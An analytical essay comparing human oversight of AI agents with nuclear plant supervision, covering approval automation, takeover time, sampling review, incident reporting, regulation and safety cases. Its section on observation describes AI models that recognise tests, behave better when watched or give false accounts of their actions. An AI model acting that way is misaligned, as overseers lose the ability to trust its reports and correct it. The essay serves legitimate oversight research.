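Automated approval also recreates one of Bainbridge's ironies. Auto mode prompts the user to step in after it has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. By then the user may have been away from the work for an hour, yet must judge actions that the software has already flagged as suspicious.

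On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week. It still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice relies on careful manual review, which Anthropic's experiment suggests is uncommon, and people who normally use auto mode will get less practice at it.

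## How nuclear operations differ from AI deployment

Much of the evidence on supervising automation comes from nuclear plants, where crews work under conditions that few users of AI agents share. A finding that depends on one of those conditions may not apply to AI, even if the study was sound.

### Understanding the system and its failures

The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators note in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024) that reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits and readily see when one is not working. With many AI systems, users learn very little about how an input leads to an output.

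This difference limits what the Halden experiment with the stuck valve can show about AI agents. Those crews knew which step the computer should carry out next, so they could clearly tell when it stopped. Someone who gives an agent an open-ended job often doesn't know what its next step should be. The experiments on doctors who received a language model's advice apply more closely to AI agents, because the doctors couldn't see how the model worked either.

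Nuclear engineers also have long records of how pumps and valves fail. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) contrasts these records with the benchmarks that AI developers rely on. It was written by a former ExxonMobil engineer now at MIRI, which wants to halt the most advanced AI research. The three regulators wrote in 2024 that no method existed for quantifying the failure probability of an AI component. Analysts therefore can't simply apply nuclear error probabilities to the supervision of AI agents.

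Symptom-based procedures partly avoid the need to list failures. If an agent contacts an unapproved server, staff can cut its access first and look for the reason later. But a reactor core stays safe as long as a few conditions hold. Nobody has an equally short list of conditions for an agent's work, because the harm depends on what the agent can reach and what its user wanted.

### Time to act and a safe state

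British inspectors expect a reactor's safety systems to cope for about half an hour without the crew, while an AI agent can delete a database in seconds. People are slow to take over from automated systems. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites research on automated cars in which people often needed about 27 seconds to recover from another task before they could take control. An agent that issued a command every five seconds would issue five more in that time.

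The three regulators sort AI uses partly by whether people have time to verify the output before it takes effect. An engineer can check a design that AI helped produce. AI that directly controls equipment may act too fast for anyone to check, so either it must work properly or a more robust system must contain its failures. By this reasoning, a program change that waits for review is much easier to supervise than a command that runs at once, even if the same agent wrote both.

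A reactor's protection system can shut the reactor down by inserting the control rods, but the core still produces heat and needs cooling. Shutting off an AI agent is simpler in that respect, but it doesn't recover a stolen password and may leave a change half finished. A protection system can also compare pressure with a fixed limit, but no single measurement separates an agent's harmful commands from its useful ones, so it is harder to know when to shut the agent off.

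The regulators suggest using conventional software to restrict an AI system's inputs and outputs. If every permitted output is safe, nobody has to trust the AI. This is probably the nuclear practice that carries over best, because it doesn't rely on a person noticing a problem as it happens. For an agent with many uses, however, restrictions tight enough to make every output safe may also remove most of its value.

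### Frequent changes and large numbers of decisions

Reactors keep much the same equipment for decades. In a passage that MeriTalk quotes, the three regulators call the speed of AI development "somewhat antithetical" to the nuclear industry's slow and methodical approach to change. They warn that retraining can introduce new biases and that test results can quickly become obsolete. A user who has learned the typical mistakes of one version of a model may watch for the wrong ones in the next version.

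AI developers have one advantage over nuclear operators, because a popular agent can easily make the thousands of attempts needed to demonstrate a low failure rate and licensed crews cannot. But someone still has to judge whether each action was right, and the developer may already have replaced the model that was tested.

A reactor has a crew on shift, while one person may supervise several AI agents that together produce more than anyone can read. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) addresses such volumes by dividing oversight into layers. Some people correct individual outputs as they appear, while others look for patterns over days or weeks and have the system retrained or redesigned.

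Looking for patterns works well for faults that recur. Suppose a reviewer reads a random 2 per cent of an agent's actions and recognises every harmful one. If the agent makes the same mistake 100 times, the chance that the reviewer sees at least one instance is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. If it makes a single disastrous mistake, the chance is 2 per cent, and the damage has usually happened by the time the reviewer sees it.

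### Licences, training and shared incidents

Reactor operators need a licence, but anyone can supervise an AI agent, including someone who couldn't do the agent's job. Gaube and colleagues argue that effective oversight must be deliberately assigned to trained people with enough time and clear responsibilities. The three regulators would add training in recognising an AI failure, taking over and putting the AI back in service.

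Results from licensed crews are therefore likely to overstate how well ordinary users would supervise AI. The comparison is not exact, because researchers often chose accidents that the crews would find difficult, while much of what AI agents do is easy to check.

Long-standing NRC rules also require nuclear plant owners to notify the agency of significant events within hours and usually to send a written report within 60 days. After Three Mile Island, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which collects lessons from these events and circulates them. No such system existed to circulate the 1977 Davis-Besse warning to other plants.

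Similar reporting duties for AI are newer and narrower. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A California law passed in 2025 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Neither law sets up an industry body to turn reports into lessons for the people who supervise agents. The nuclear record suggests that such a body would help, but that some supervisors would still repeat mistakes it had warned them about.

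### Models that behave differently under observation

In a nuclear plant, a gauge can stick or a valve light can give a wrong indication, but these faults don't depend on who is looking. An AI model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. It may also give a false account of what it did or why. This can happen without anything like a human wish to deceive, because training favours outputs that score well, and a convincing explanation can score well even if it is false.

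The closest comparison to an AI system in a nuclear plant is the crew, since people also behave better when they know an inspector is present. Reactor physics does not change during an inspection, so a crew can use a pump test to predict how the pump will work tomorrow under similar conditions.

MIRI's engineer explains the danger using a distinction refineries make between evident and hidden failures. A flat tyre is evident because the driver notices it, while a flat spare is hidden until someone needs it. AI developers sometimes test whether a model will misbehave by giving it an opportunity in a simulated setting. If they then train the model to pass such tests, it may learn to behave well, or it may learn to recognise the tests. In the second case, training has turned an evident failure into a hidden one. The engineer presents this as a concern and does not estimate how often it happens.

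A small calculation shows how much this could weaken a good test result. Let q be the chance that a model misbehaves when it has an opportunity in real use, and r the chance that it recognises a test and behaves well for that reason. The rate of misbehaviour in tests is then

q(1 − r).

After 3,000 tests without misbehaviour, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the model misbehaves in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 tests. If the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, its rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't recognise one could be higher. The same limit applies to that rate if the model never recognises a test, but the rate could be as high as 1 in 100 if it recognises nine tests in ten. If it recognises every test, the results set no limit on the rate. Testers usually don't know what share of tests the model recognises.

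Supervisors can reduce the problem by relying on evidence the model does not control, such as network logs and lists of changed files. Tests that closely resemble ordinary work should also lower r. A second AI model can watch the first, though the two may make the same mistakes.

### What high-reliability engineering can offer

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued in 2021 that many people worried about catastrophic AI were making a serious mistake by rejecting safety practices from other engineering fields. He later called for hundreds of pages setting out how AI should behave in each application and how much error is acceptable. Steven Byrnes disagrees with him in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026). Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who used to work at an engineering firm where colleagues built equipment for a spacecraft that had to survive in the sun's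 outer atmosphere.

Those colleagues knew exactly what each device had to do and in what conditions. They had models that predicted its performance from its parts, and they ran tests to compare measurements with those predictions. A mismatch meant they had overlooked something, even if the device passed. Byrnes thinks nobody could write such a specification for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Much of its value would come from doing things nobody had thought of, such as founding a company in an industry that doesn't yet exist.

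But he doesn't think AI developers can ignore these practices. An AGI would have to behave well the first time it had the chance to seize lasting power, just as the spacecraft's sensor had to work the first time. He considers deep understanding and careful testing the minimum needed for this, but says he doesn't know how to achieve them for AGI and doubts that AI companies have the ability or desire to try.

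One reader replied that engineers could aim lower, for example at a 99.99 per cent success rate on a narrow task. Byrnes answered that a car may be that reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail in cold rain. His point is strongest for AI far more capable than today's agents. When an agent has few permissions and works on a copy of a program, real use can be quite similar to the tests and people can reverse most errors, so the lower aim seems worthwhile.

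Another reader recommended the methods of Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who criticised both Perrow and the Berkeley group. Her methods start from the outcomes to avoid and the conditions that make them possible, so nobody has to specify everything the system should do. For example, ordinary software can enforce a short rule such as "The agent cannot reach live data during development". Byrnes's objection applies to broader prohibitions, such as "don't break the law", because a capable AI may find loopholes in the wording and nobody knows how to make it reliably follow the intended meaning.

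Other people want AI companies to become high-reliability organisations like those the Berkeley group studied. The companies would investigate near misses as seriously as accidents, let staff report mistakes without fear, and give decisions to whoever knows most about the problem. Supporters think companies should start early because such a culture takes years to build. One hospital that adopted these practices reported that its serious safety events fell to zero over nine years. The hospital had no comparison group, and the count depended on what staff recognised as a departure from good care.

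This proposal is better suited to the daily running of agents than to research. Air traffic controllers do roughly the same job every day and soon learn of mistakes, whereas researchers may not find out for months that a model has a dangerous flaw. Deferring to expertise is also harder in an AI company, because the person who knows most about making a model capable may know little about how it could cause harm. Still, OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack were partly failures to report and escalate, which these practices are meant to prevent.

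### Overseers without power

Critics argue that the phrase "human in the loop" often describes a person with little influence. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare this use of the phrase to misleading environmental advertising. They point out that some rights under Europe's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A company can therefore remove those protections by adding a person to the process, even one who approves everything. They also cite the researcher Ben Green, who argued in 2022 that requiring human oversight lets government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid blame for the resulting harm.

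Wilson and colleagues also cite a review of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was clearest where the AI was better than the people. This somewhat supports Bainbridge's doubts about people checking a machine that outperforms them, although the combination may still do better than a person working alone.

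Gaube and colleagues, who want to improve human oversight, share the concern that overseers may be held responsible for harm they cannot prevent. By contrast, an American reactor operator can shut the reactor down without asking permission. But the power to stop is of little use if the people who hold it are reluctant to use it, as when the staff who received OpenAI's alert in June 2026 advised that the test could continue.

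Green's claim that no evidence shows oversight improves results now looks too strong, because Anthropic's testers stopped about one dangerous command in seven. But a company that relied on them as its only protection would still be using the phrase just as the critics describe.

### Nuclear licences, Article 14 and safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear sites use the term, and American applicants submit a similar safety analysis report, which the NRC reviews independently. Once a plant is running, its owner may make some changes without approval, but must evaluate them first and seek approval if they could raise the risk by more than a minimal amount.

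Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or serves as a safety component in electricity supply. The high-risk duties now start in December 2027. According to Saghafian and colleagues, overseers must have access to the system's capabilities and limits, avoid relying on it too much, and be able to detect problems and stop or change what it does. The Act also generally requires two people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it.

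These requirements are sensible, but the Act sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors. A company could provide a stop button and a warning about automation bias without testing whether anyone notices a planted fault. Article 14 also usually doesn't cover general coding agents, because whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on what people use it for.

By 2026, AI developers had also begun to publish voluntary safety cases or similar documents, such as "risk reports". The table compares the three arrangements.

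| | American reactor | High-risk AI under the EU Act | Voluntary safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the evidence before use | The NRC | Usually the company that supplies the system | The developer, sometimes with outside reviewers |
| What overseers must show | They pass the regulator's examinations | Their employer must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority | Whatever the developer decides |
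| What happens if safety falls short | The NRC can refuse a licence or order a shutdown | Authorities can impose fines or take the system off the market | The developer decides |

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) judges developers' safety frameworks by the standards of critical engineering and criticises them for drawing system boundaries too narrowly, explaining too little about which risks are tolerable, and lacking theories that would justify confidence in the AI's behaviour. A safety case that covers only the model, for example, would leave out the network through which OpenAI's test agents reached the internet. MIRI's engineer adds that, as far as he knew in late 2025, no major developer had published a concrete estimate of the risk remaining after its safeguards.

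Nuclear licensing is changing too. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal that may be the NRC's most important licensing change in a generation. The agency has also agreed to let applicants reuse data from military and Energy Department reactor projects. Critics feared this would weaken civilian oversight, but the agency replied that it would still review each application independently (FedScoop, *NRC finalizes rule*).

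### AI in nuclear plants and safety reviews

Nearly all of the 94 American reactors were offered AI for their operations in 2026, and most accepted, according to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). So far the main use is finding information. The Diablo Canyon plant in California adopted generative AI only to help workers navigate technical documents, according to The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025). The company behind that tool has since launched an assistant for the whole industry, which draws on operating records and NRC documents. A troubleshooting version is in development, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026).

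A search tool can still affect safety. The Diablo Canyon crew that worked from an outdated draft in 2009 would have benefited from a tool that found the approved plan. But if the tool had returned the old draft with a confident summary, the crew might have been less likely to question it. A troubleshooting tool would suggest what is wrong with the equipment, so operators would be in much the same position as doctors who receive a diagnosis from a language model.

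The three regulators give another example of indirect risk, in which a plant uses AI to decide which turbine maintenance it can skip. The turbine is not a safety system, but with less maintenance it shuts down more often, and each time the reactor may have to shut down too. The plant therefore depends on its protection system more often, even though the AI does not act on that system directly.

The United States has no special set of nuclear rules for AI yet. In 2024, the NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides and found them generally sufficient, though some areas might need clarification. Nuclear Engineering International lists operator training and software for safety-related uses among the gaps. The joint paper by the three regulators is explicitly neither a requirement nor guidance. For an AI adviser in a control room, the regulators would expect the plant's owner to apply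 the existing standards for control rooms and software, identify what those standards don't cover, and find ways to manage the remaining risk.

Regulators are also practising on hypothetical cases. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes an international exercise in which participants prepared a mock safety case for AI that monitors a plant in real time.

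AI has been adopted faster for paperwork. In Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026), Idaho National Laboratory scientist Jackson Harter says AI can get an expert "between 70 and 90%" of the way with work such as drafting safety documents. He says the expert must still check the result and remains responsible for it. His percentages are an impression and don't measure how often experts catch the remaining errors.

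The NRC also uses AI itself. Its strategic plan lists reviews of licence renewals and power increases among the uses, and an official says the technology is cutting months off review times. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reports that the agency's chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, wants these gains without any loss of quality or independence.

That may be difficult if applicants and reviewers use similar models, because the models could overlook the same flaw. The human reviewer would then be the main independent check, but NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced" people. Reviewers could protect some of their independence by writing down the main safety questions about a design before they read an AI system's analysis of it.
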